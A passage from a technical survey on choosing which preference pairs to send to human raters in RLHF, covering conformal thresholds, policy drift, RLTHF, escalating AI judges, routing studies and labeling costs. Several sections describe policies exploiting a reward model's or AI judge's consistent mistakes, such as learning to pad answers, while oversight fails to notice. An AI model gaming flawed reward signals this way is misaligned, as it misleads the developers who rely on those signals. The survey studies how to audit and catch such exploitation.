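For the lentil soup and the chili, the model and the rater are both wrong half the time, so the left side is zero for any k and a label isn't worth requesting. For a new habit that appears in 50 answers, where the model is right 70% of the time and raters almost always agree, the left side is about 15, so a label is well worth its cost. Chow's original rule handles both cases badly, because it would always ask about the recipes and, at a label cost of 0.35, would never ask about the habit. Developers don't know k or h before asking, but they can estimate h from past disagreement on similar pairs, and the uncertainty estimates described earlier, such as the Laplace formula, give some indication of k.

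### Conformal calibration

All of these thresholds depend on the reward model's stated probabilities. Conformal calibration instead uses a set of human labels to find a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whether or not the probabilities are accurate. For preference pairs it can work like this:

1. Pick pairs at random, collect rater choices for them and keep them out of the reward model's training data.
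2. Give each pair a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A high score means that the choice surprised the model.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. With n scores sorted from lowest to highest, take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new pair, keep every choice that would score at or below the threshold. If one choice remains, accept it. Otherwise, ask a rater.

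Suppose there are nine calibration pairs with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.90, and α is 20%. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62. If the model gives A a 70% chance in a new pair, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.70, so only A remains and the pair doesn't need a rater. At 55%, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.55, so both remain and the pair goes to a rater. With this threshold, developers ask a rater whenever the model's confidence in its preferred response is 62% or lower.

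The remaining choices are guaranteed to include the rater's actual choice at least 80% of the time. Papers also use "coverage" for this share, but "capture rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases the model decides. The guarantee assumes that the new pair comes from the same source as the nine. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the ten places when all ten are sorted, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, where it doesn't exceed the threshold.

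*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses this test to decide which images to send to people. If only one label remains, it accepts the model's label. Otherwise, it uses each expert's past mistakes to choose one suited to the image, without training a rejector. In *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), a language model answers multiple-choice questions and sends a question to a person when too many options remain. Raising the permitted number of options sends fewer questions to people, but the model's accuracy on the questions it keeps falls toward its ordinary accuracy.

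The capture rate can overstate the accuracy of the accepted predictions, because pairs with both choices remaining always count as captured. All the misses therefore fall on the pairs the model decides alone. If the model decides half of the pairs and the overall miss rate is 20%, then 40% of its own decisions are wrong. Developers who care about the accepted pairs should directly bound selective risk, the error rate on those pairs. Geifman and El-Yaniv pose this as the problem of finding a threshold that meets a risk target at a given confidence level while letting the model decide as many pairs as possible.

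The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true capture rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points when the threshold is computed from nine labels, 4 points with 99 labels, and 1.3 points with 999.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the method to RLHF. Their reward model predicts a range for each answer's reward, and they use held-out data to make the ranges wide enough to contain the true reward at a chosen rate. They give answers with wider ranges less influence on training, but they don't request labels. Their coverage theorem assumes that the calibration data and the policy's answers during training are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. But the calibration data come from the same distribution as the reward model's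 training data, and the paper's argument for the method is that the policy inevitably moves outside that distribution.

### How a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Suppose the policy in the nine-label example starts writing very long answers. The reward model is 95% confident in the longer answer of each new pair, but raters would choose the shorter one 40% of the time. Each of those choices would have a score of 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.62, so the capture rate falls from 80% to 60%. The reward model has become unreliable, but no pair goes to a rater because 95% is well above the confidence level at which developers ask for a label.

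Researchers in robotics and control have run into the same problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) makes the stronger claim that every policy update violates exchangeability.

*C-GRPO* (2026) proves that the capture rate falls by no more than the total-variation distance between the old and new data, apart from a small correction for sample size. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any event. The paper's method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues saw lists rise from about 8% of answers to about half,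 so the distance there is roughly 42 points or more. The 88% guarantee that *C-GRPO* targets would then fall to 46% at best, below the 50% expected from picking one of two answers at random.

The actual capture rate may be much higher than the bound. *C-GRPO* calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on school math problems and tested it on graduate-level science questions, and the capture rate stayed well above the theoretical minimum. However, a bound this loose is easy to exceed, and the test changed the questions without testing how further training would change the answers.

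### What it costs to repair the threshold

The most direct fix is to recalibrate with labels on the current policy's answers, as the 2025 planning paper does after each update. If developers accept a standard deviation of 4 points, each round takes 99 labels, so ten rounds take about 1,000. Reducing the standard deviation to 1.3 points raises the ten-round total to about 10,000. Developers have to choose these pairs at random, because the pairs a trigger selects are harder than the rest. Once the next calibration set arrives, they can add the old labels to the reward model's training data.

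Recalibration is always slightly out of date because the policy changes again as soon as training resumes. The planning paper therefore adds a safety margin to the threshold, equal to the size of the policy change times a constant that limits how strongly the environment can react. Control engineers can sometimes work out such a constant, but it is harder to see how to get one for a reward model, because a small policy change can introduce a new habit that raters dislike.

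Adaptive methods adjust the threshold after each label. With a target miss rate of 20%, a developer might raise the threshold by 0.04 after every miss and lower it by 0.01 after every hit. These changes cancel out when one label in five is a miss. In the long-answer example, 40% are misses, so the threshold rises by 0.01 per label on average. It takes about 33 labels to go from 0.62 to 0.95, where these pairs would start going to raters.

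But the update depends on misses among the pairs the model decided alone, which have no human labels, so developers would have to audit a random share of them. If raters check one pair in twenty, collecting 33 labels takes 660 pairs, and the policy keeps training on bad scores in the meantime. The guarantee allows this. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one recent online method of this kind controls only the long-run average miss rate, so a later good stretch can offset a bad one.

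Weighted methods reuse the old labels. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes one version that weights each calibration score in proportion to how likely it is under the new conditions, and another that gives recent scores more weight, for cases where the change is gradual and hard to model. The likelihood version suits RLHF because developers can compute exactly how likely each policy is to write a given answer. The weight for a pair is the product of the two answers' probability ratios.

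These likelihood ratios become extreme quickly. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to write each token of a 500-token answer, the ratio for the whole answer is about 145. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration pairs resemble what the policy writes now and have a weight of 90, while the other 990 have a weight of 0.1. By the standard formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 12 unweighted ones. When the policy has changed a lot, a developer has little choice but to buy new labels.

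Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem with simple weights in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. Each round's policy depends on data from earlier rounds, so the observations aren't independent. The exact correction considers every order in which the data could have appeared, and the number of orders grows factorially. Guo and colleagues approximate this correction with a fast matrix-scaling algorithm and prove that the upper bound on their estimator's variance is no higher than the bound for ordinary weighting.

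The method is also meant to give a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average violation rate. A policy that breaks a rule 10% of the time on average might do so 5% of the time in half of all runs and 15% in the other half. The method therefore adds a safety margin so that the violation rate stays below the tolerance with a chosen probability in each round. The guarantee holds only approximately for finite data, and it assumes that prompts keep coming from the same source and that developers have a fallback policy they know to be safe.

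*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy can move from a trusted one by capping the ratio of their probabilities. It uses data from earlier policies to find the largest cap that keeps the weighted risk estimate within the tolerance. In a synthetic sequence-design task with a small language model, unrestricted training pushed the share of invalid sequences above 80%. The cap kept that share under control, and moderate caps slightly improved the best results, probably because the policy wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee holds only on average, and the proof assumes exact weights, while the experiments approximate them.

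Such a cap could also serve as a trigger. If training keeps hitting the cap, the existing labels no longer support moving further, and developers need to collect more. This would suit a team that can pause training, but conformal work on preference training hasn't used it so far. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), for example, gives guarantees for DPO on a fixed dataset and leaves the online case to future work.

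### A trigger in preference training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents a learner that requests a label only when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The theoretical and practical versions of the learner measure uncertainty differently.

Like Zhao and Jun's theorems, the theoretical version assumes that reward is a fixed weighted sum of known features. It measures a pair's uncertainty much as the Laplace estimate does and asks for a label only if that uncertainty exceeds the threshold Γ. Each label reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so after enough labels nothing exceeds Γ and the requests stop. The number of requests is at most proportional to d/Γ², ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of features, and this bound doesn't depend on how long training runs. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one still holds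 when the policy changes, because the features and their weights stay the same whatever the policy writes. Setting Γ properly requires knowing the smallest reward gap between the best answer and any worse one. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when that gap is unknown.

In the practical version, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, the measure is the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The learner gets the human label if the gap is below Γ and otherwise trains on its own prediction, a pseudo-label. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but only this reading fits the description and the query counts.) This is Chow's rule with the label cost set by Γ. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to 82% confidence, and so to a label cost of 0.18. Like near-tie sampling, the gap doesn't distinguish a lack of data from a real tie. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof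 doesn't cover this version.

They ran one pass over about 62,000 pairs and averaged the results on six public benchmarks, one of which, GSM8K, tests school math:

| Training | Confidence below which it asks | Labels | Average score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | 0 | 57.29 | 27.90 |
| Γ = 1.0 | 73% | 16,000 | 58.12 | 20.39 |
| Γ = 1.3 | 79% | 24,000 | 58.59 | 24.41 |
| Γ = 1.5 | 82% | 32,000 | 59.01 | 28.51 |
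| Γ = 1.8 | 86% | 43,000 | 58.80 | 29.26 |
| DPO, every label | always | 62,000 | 58.66 | 29.72 |

The main claim is that the trigger beat full DPO with about half the labels, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. DPO stopped after 35,700 labels already scored 58.60, so half the dataset gave nearly all the benefit without any selection. The trigger's 0.35-point lead over full DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 45.52 against 41.88. On the other five benchmarks, the trigger averaged 61.70 and full DPO averaged 62.01. At the two lowest thresholds, math ability fell below that of the starting policy.

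When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs from training instead of giving them pseudo-labels, the average was between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly worse than DPO. So the gain came more from the pseudo-labels than from the choice of pairs. At Γ = 1.0, the learner used 40,000 human labels without pseudo-labels and only 16,000 with them. This drop is worrying, because the likely cause is that training on its own predictions pushes the implicit rewards further apart, which makes the learner more confident and leaves fewer pairs below the threshold.

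The experiment used answers and labels from a public dataset, so asking a human meant looking up a stored label. It didn't test whether the threshold still works on the new kinds of answers a policy starts to write as it trains.

### Labels during online reinforcement learning

In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues chose which problems to label while the policy was training on its own answers. Their labels are correct answers to math problems instead of preferences. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions, and GRPO rewards those that match the label. If a problem has no label, the most common answer among the eight is used as a pseudo-label.

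Training on pseudo-labels alone improved the policy for a while, then caused it to collapse. Pseudo-label accuracy fell steadily before the collapse, as the policy learned from its own mistakes and repeated them. Training was stable when the researchers masked the wrong pseudo-labels, which requires knowing the true answers.

They then allowed true labels for 20% of the problems and compared ways to pick them. One rule chose problems where the eight answers were most spread out (entropy), and another chose those where the policy gave its own text the lowest probability. The scores are averages over six math tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model:

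| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, pseudo-labels only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20%, random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20%, highest entropy | 22.53 | 31.54 | 36.88 |
| 20%, lowest probability | 22.23 | 32.74 | 36.15 |
| 20%, learned classifiers | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Choosing by the policy's own confidence was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than choosing at random. More surprisingly, labeling a random 20% of the problems was no better than having no labels, because the wrong pseudo-labels on the rest cancelled the benefit.

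Part of the reason is that uncertainty doesn't measure how much harm a wrong label does. Wang and colleagues measure that harm as the distance between the training signals from the pseudo-label and the true label. Suppose five of the eight solutions answer 12, three answer 15, and 15 is correct. The pseudo-label rewards the five wrong solutions and penalizes the three right ones, reversing the correct signal. The distance is 5.7, the maximum for eight solutions. If all eight answers differ and none is correct, the distance is 2.8. The entropy rule would request a label for the second problem before the first, although by this measure a label on the first would correct an error twice as large. If all eight agree on the same wrong answer, the distance is zero, because GRPO only compares the answers with one another and equal rewards produce no training signal.

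This distance can't be computed without the true label, so their method, CARE, trains two small classifiers that use the policy's internal representations, the length of the solutions and how the answers cluster. One estimates whether the pseudo-label is right. The 10% to 25% of problems with the most reliable pseudo-labels keep them, with less weight when the estimate is less certain. The other classifier estimates the distance for the remaining problems, and the 20% of problems with the highest estimates get true labels. CARE leaves the rest out of training. The classifiers learn from each new batch of labels, so they partly keep up with the policy as it changes.

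This resembles learning to defer more than Chow's rule, since the decision to ask depends on a record of actual mistakes. Some of the improvement comes from discarding all the pseudo-labels, though, since the other selection rules also did better when the researchers trained only on the labeled 20%. A control that picked randomly among the unreliable problems did worse than the full method, which suggests that the choice of labels also helped.

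In triggered relabeling, the reward model's scores on unlabeled answers serve as the pseudo-labels. An answer that looks unreliable but isn't worth a human label could be left out of training, an option that a simple ask-or-accept threshold ignores. The classifiers may be harder to carry over. They learn from mismatches, which are always real mistakes when a math problem has one right answer. With preference labels, many mismatches would only be differences of opinion.

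## Dividing labels between AI judges and people

When Ji and colleagues' learner skips a human label, it trains on its own guess instead. Developers can often get a better guess from a separate language model, an AI judge, which reads both answers and picks one. If the judge labels most pairs and people label only those it is likely to get wrong, the same number of human labels can cover many more pairs. But the judge's mistakes are hard to find without already having the human labels, especially those it makes with high confidence.

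### AI labels in place of human ones

Researchers call training on AI labels alone reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They fitted one reward model to existing human labels and another to labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then trained a small policy against each. For summaries, people preferred the human-label policy to the starting policy 73% of the time and the AI-label policy 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. On a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-label policy's replies harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy.

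The judge's choice depended partly on which answer came first, so the team asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Training on human and AI labels together brought no improvement over human labels alone, but the team thought other ways of combining them might work.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and having an AI judge score each answer during training. A general-purpose judge doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, because it wasn't trained on the starting policy's answers. In 74% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting policy's. But nobody corrects the judge, so training can exploit its consistent mistakes.

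Two policies can be equally good even if the judge and the raters disagree about many pairs. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72% of chatbot answers and 76% of summaries. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that disagreements between LLM judges and people are often systematic, and a reward model can learn a consistent mistake more easily than a random one.

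### How RLTHF picks pairs for people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the judge's mistakes by fitting a reward model to its labels and checking which labels the reward model finds hard to reconcile with the rest. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method works in rounds:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, following a written description of the task and its criteria.
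2. Developers fit a reward model to those labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one. They sort the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest.
4. They find two sharp bends in the sorted curve. Gaps fall steeply until the elbow, and the labels before it are mostly right. Gaps fall steeply again after the knee, where the labels are least reliable.
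5. They mirror the elbow to get the reflection point. If the elbow is at a gap of +3, the reflection point is at −3. Beyond it, the reward model strongly prefers the answer that the judge rejected, so developers reverse those labels without asking anyone.
6. People label a batch of pairs starting from the reflection point.
7. Developers build a new training set from the human-labeled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labeled pairs with larger gaps. They leave out a margin of pairs before the knee, refit the reward model and go back to step 3.

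A reward model can contradict a label it was trained on because it mostly learns patterns that many pairs share. If the judge usually prefers accurate summaries but once chose an inaccurate one, the other labels outweigh that choice, and the pair ends up with a small or negative reward gap.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs of chatbot replies) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries). They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labeled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then relabeled the whole dataset, and they trained a policy on the result with DPO. GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF, and human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised this to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the dataset raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

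The paper's headline claim is that these few labels match the quality of a fully human-labeled dataset. The win rates below are against the starting policy:

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

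The last two rows differ because the "human" labels in the tests are not exactly what people chose. Xu and colleagues collected no new labels and instead looked up the ones stored in the datasets. Before doing so, they fitted a reward model to all the stored labels and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and all the experiments treated the altered labels as the truth.

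There was a reason to alter the labels, since the original ones contain many mistakes and policies trained on the altered ones won more often. But the altered labels are easier for a reward model to predict, because a reward model has already removed the choices that such models find difficult. This may be why accuracy on HH-RLHF eventually reached 91.8%, far above the rate at which raters usually agree with each other. Altering the labels also makes the simulated raters perfectly reliable, whereas real raters would sometimes be wrong about the difficult pairs in step 6, and step 7 would repeat each mistake four times.

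Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so no person assessed the final policies either. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. RLTHF's leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the full altered dataset are about twice the sampling error of the difference between two win rates, which excludes variation between training runs. The evidence that targeting beats random choice is stronger, at least on HH-RLHF, where the lead is 5.6 points.

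Human labels did little unless other steps limited the influence of the judge's errors. In a test starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but no repetition and no margin before the knee, accuracy reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. Wang and colleagues' randomly chosen true labels failed in math training for much the same reason.

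RLTHF improves the labels on a fixed set of pairs and trains a policy once at the end. Its experiments therefore don't show whether the bends in the curve still separate good labels from bad ones when the answers come from a policy trained against the reward model.

### Judges that escalate

In RLTHF, developers don't know in advance how many of the judge's remaining labels are wrong. Jung and colleagues limit that number. A user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and their method finds a confidence threshold above which the judge meets it.

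The judge's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding which comparisons to send to people. When GPT-4 Turbo judged chatbot answers, its stated probabilities differed from the observed rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge five times, each time with five example choices meant to represent a different annotator, and average the probabilities, so confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree. This cut the average gap to about 10 points.

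The method starts with 500 human-labeled pairs and a threshold so strict that the judge accepts almost nothing. It then lowers the threshold gradually and counts how often the accepted labels disagree with people. Suppose the judge accepts 200 pairs at some threshold and is wrong on 20. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher, so the method uses a 90% confidence upper limit, which is about 13%. It stops lowering the threshold when this limit would exceed the permitted error. This guarantee holds with 90% probability for the particular 500 labels, unlike a conformal guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets.

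Escalation means passing a pair to a stronger model. Mistral 7B, a small open model, judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the pairs on which it isn't confident, and GPT-4 Turbo takes what is left. If GPT-4 Turbo isn't confident either, the system gives no label. These are the averages over 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Dataset and target agreement | Labeled by AI | No label | Runs that met the target |
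|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 90.5% |

When the team skipped the upper limit and took the lowest threshold that met the 85% target on the calibration pairs, GPT-4 Turbo met the target on new pairs in only 54.4% of runs.

The paper leaves the pairs its judges decline unlabeled, but someone training a policy could send them to raters. At the 85% target, raters would label more than a third of the pairs, compared with 6–7% in RLTHF. People also find the declined pairs harder. In a check with 3 to 5 annotators per pair, an average of 82% sided with the majority on pairs the judges declined, compared with 90% on pairs they labeled, so part of the judges' uncertainty is aleatoric.

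The method also assumes that an AI judge is less likely to disagree with people when it is more confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail in practice and proposes training a separate confidence estimator.

### Does routing to people improve on the judge?

The best evidence that an AI judge's confidence can show which items to give to people comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They sampled its verdict on each sentence 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. The judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. When people took over the 280 sentences on which the judge's confidence was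 62% or lower, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the judge 60.5%. The team chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

A broader test found almost no gain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with three-person committees on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, ranging from cultural knowledge to spotting deception. Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the committees on 62.5%. Each answered some questions correctly that the other missed, so always choosing the correct one when they differed would give 78.0%. Across 260 routing configurations, however, the best routing rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the committee.

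Sonnet's low confidence did not reliably show when a person would do better. When its five sampled answers disagreed, people were right more often than Sonnet on cultural questions but less often on reasoning puzzles. Low confidence marks a hard question, and a person may find it just as hard. Jain and colleagues studied a single task where people could look things up, and there the judge's confidence tracked its accuracy well.

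One of the eight datasets consists of preference pairs. On its test pairs, Sonnet predicted the original user's choice 53.4% of the time and the committees 46.1%, and no routing rule improved on Sonnet alone. At least one of the two was right on about 70% of the pairs, but two independent coin flips would achieve 75%, so the figure doesn't show that either source had information the other lacked.

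In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) propose routing preference labels by features of the prompt and answers instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which GPT-5.4 mini read only the question and followed written rules about what people do better, such as looking up named people or recognizing manipulation. The rules came from an earlier study on other tasks. Accuracy was about one point below the AI's alone and 15 points below the ceiling. The routing was also unstable, since adding examples to the prompt changed whether a person or the AI got 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

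The preference pairs suggest that labels could be divided by how similar the two replies are. When people and Sonnet disagreed on nearly identical replies, people matched the original choice 42 times and Sonnet 25. When they disagreed on the other pairs, Sonnet matched it 75 times and people 28. But the researchers found this pattern after seeing the answers, and a reward model learns very little from labels on nearly identical replies.

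### When the judge is confident and wrong

Gemini made a confident mistake on one of those preference pairs. A user asked whether studies had found that music could have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, and the other had a generic opening and closing paragraph instead. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the reply with the question. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the reply with the generic paragraphs, and Gemini was 100% confident that the movie reference was irrelevant. The test left out the earlier conversation, which may explain the reference, so the wrong label isn't necessarily an error of reasoning.

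A rule that sends only low-confidence pairs to people would accept Gemini's choice. Escalating to a second model wouldn't help if the first were confident, and the second might make the same mistake, as Sonnet did here. Across the test questions, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the two models' results and 0.41 between a model's results and the committees'. People are therefore a more independent check than a second model.

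RLTHF can catch a judge's confident mistake only if it contradicts the judge's usual preferences. If the judge usually dislikes padding, the reward model learns to dislike it too, so the gap for this pair is small or negative and a person may see it. If the judge favors padding everywhere, the reward model learns to favor it, the pair gets a large gap, and the wrong label stays in the training set, treated as reliable.

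Such mistakes are common. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the judge made about 236 errors, about 125 of them above the threshold, where no person would look. Shi and colleagues found that on unsafe household-robot tasks, Sonnet's five unanimous answers blocked 39 correct human answers.

Two of the methods include a check on confident labels. Before its first round, RLTHF has people label a sample of the pairs with large gaps. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs on HH-RLHF. It would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task, but if 2% of the confident labels were wrong because of padding, it would contain only about three of those errors, which would look like ordinary disagreement among raters. *Trust or Escalate* uses 500 calibration labels to limit the overall error rate, but doesn't correct the errors. At the 85% target, the judges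 would label about 6,300 of 10,000 pairs and could get about 950 of them wrong, and all 950 errors could favor the padded reply without violating the guarantee. The routing rules in the other two studies have no check on confident answers once the threshold is set.

Developers could have people label a random share of the confident pairs throughout training. Raters should not see the judge's opinion first. On questions Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that committees were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% when the interface showed Sonnet's suggested answers, but the study did not verify that raters were assigned to the two conditions at random. Jain and colleagues got better results by showing only search results and quoted evidence, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

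Comparing the audited labels by feature would help distinguish a judge's consistent bias from scattered errors. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models the difference between a judge's scores and people's as a weighted sum of measurable features. If padding added 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge prefers a reply, the judge would choose the padded reply 62% of the time when people were evenly split.

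The audit has to continue because training makes the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly prefers more common. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee still held when the calibration and test answers came from different models, but those models had not been trained to score well with the judge. Suppose raters audit 200 confident pairs per round and ordinarily disagree with 30 of the judge's labels. If the judge wrongly prefers a padded answer in 2% of pairs, raters disagree with about 33 labels, too small a change to notice. If the policy learns to pad and the error spreads to 20% of pairs, they disagree with about 64.

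## What human labels cost and how long they take

If a comparison takes five minutes, auditing 200 confident pairs per round takes about 17 hours of a rater's time. Most developers can afford this, since a crowd worker's comparison costs between ten cents and two dollars, though a specialist's costs several times as much. Turnaround time is the harder limit, because labeling firms usually deliver in weekly batches and a policy can change a great deal in a week.

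### Minutes per comparison

Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take about 8,300 hours, or four years for one full-time rater. At the same rate, 1,000 comparisons take 83 hours, or about a day for ten raters.

Labeling time depends mostly on how much there is to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took just under a minute on average to choose between two chatbot replies, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasons aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes on average to compare two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. Long questions about images took more than eight minutes each in *MM-RLHF* (2025). The first two studies excluded long pauses or unusually slow items, so the paid time was probably longer.

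Five minutes per comparison is a fair middle estimate for general chat data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. On average, each has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of 1,700 characters each. Reading those roughly 1,000 words takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace. The rater then has to choose between the answers and write the one- or two-sentence justification the project required.

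Raters who are rushed can give bad labels. Gleave and Irving describe an early summarization project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a model that copied the first few sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, because hurried raters can quickly see that a copied sentence is accurate.

Developers can also get more training data each time a rater reads a pair of answers. In the text-span study, raters who chose an answer and also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds instead of 419. Each disliked passage yielded an extra synthetic training pair, so one comparison produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. These pairs all concern the same prompt and the same two answers, though, so they probably improve a reward model less than the same number of pairs on different prompts would.

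### Crowd and specialist prices

Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, recommends paying at least £9 an hour, about $12. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid that rate to have 5,000 TikTok comments labeled as hateful or not. Prolific's fee added a third to the wages, bringing the total to $416, or 8.3 cents per label. Judging a short comment takes seconds, so preference labels cost at least this much. At the same wage and fee, $16 an hour in total, a five-minute comparison costs $1.33.

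In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that human-labeled samples cost $1.30 to $1.55 each in labor alone, based on a 2022 crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. They estimate that a synthetic pair, written and judged by language models, costs one or two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range for human labels, 10 to 70 cents per pair, for a small trained team that spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each. In his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert, who has bought preference data for Hugging Face, estimates that a human preference costs about $1 and sometimes more than $10.

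Specialists account for much of that spread. Wang, Zeng and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for other languages. More than half of their dataset needed raters with one of these qualifications. They don't report what the specialists earned. Scale AI, one of the two firms that supplied their raters, sets pay by project, skills and local living costs, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The table below assumes that a specialist costs $80 an hour including fees, five times the crowd rate.

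| Comparison | Time | Crowd, $16 an hour | Specialist, $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot replies, choice only | 57 seconds | $0.25 | $1.27 |
| Middle estimate | 5 minutes | $1.33 | $6.67 |
| Two long answers to a hard question | 7 minutes | $1.86 | $9.31 |
| Long question about an image | 8 minutes | $2.13 | $10.67 |

On the middle estimate, 100,000 comparisons cost about $133,000 from a crowd and $667,000 from specialists. A batch of 1,000 costs $1,330 or $6,670.

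### Labels that fail quality control

These prices are for labels as raters submit them, and some of those labels are never used to train the reward model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five people judge every pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the rest, which is 40% of the judgments for a pair with five raters. They removed the whole pair if the remaining three differed by more than two points, or if any rater had called both answers invalid. They kept pairs that averaged to a tie in the public dataset but left them out of the reward model's training data.

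Checking labels takes labor too. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, about 200 raters in the United States labeled the data, and at least two people then reviewed each annotation. The *MM-RLHF* team sent low-quality samples back for a second round.

Published accounts rarely give the share of labels rejected, so any estimate of the full price has to assume one. If four raters judge each pair and a third of the pairs are rejected, getting 1,000 usable pairs takes 1,500 pairs and 6,000 judgments, or 500 hours of work. The price per usable pair rises from $1.33 to $8 for crowd workers and from $6.67 to $40 for specialists, and ten raters need more than a week instead of a day.

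Triggered relabeling would probably do worse than that assumed third, because the pairs a reward model is uncertain about include many that people also disagree on, and a disagreement rule like the one above removes those pairs. Buying one label per pair is much cheaper, but then developers can't distinguish a careless rater from a real difference of opinion.

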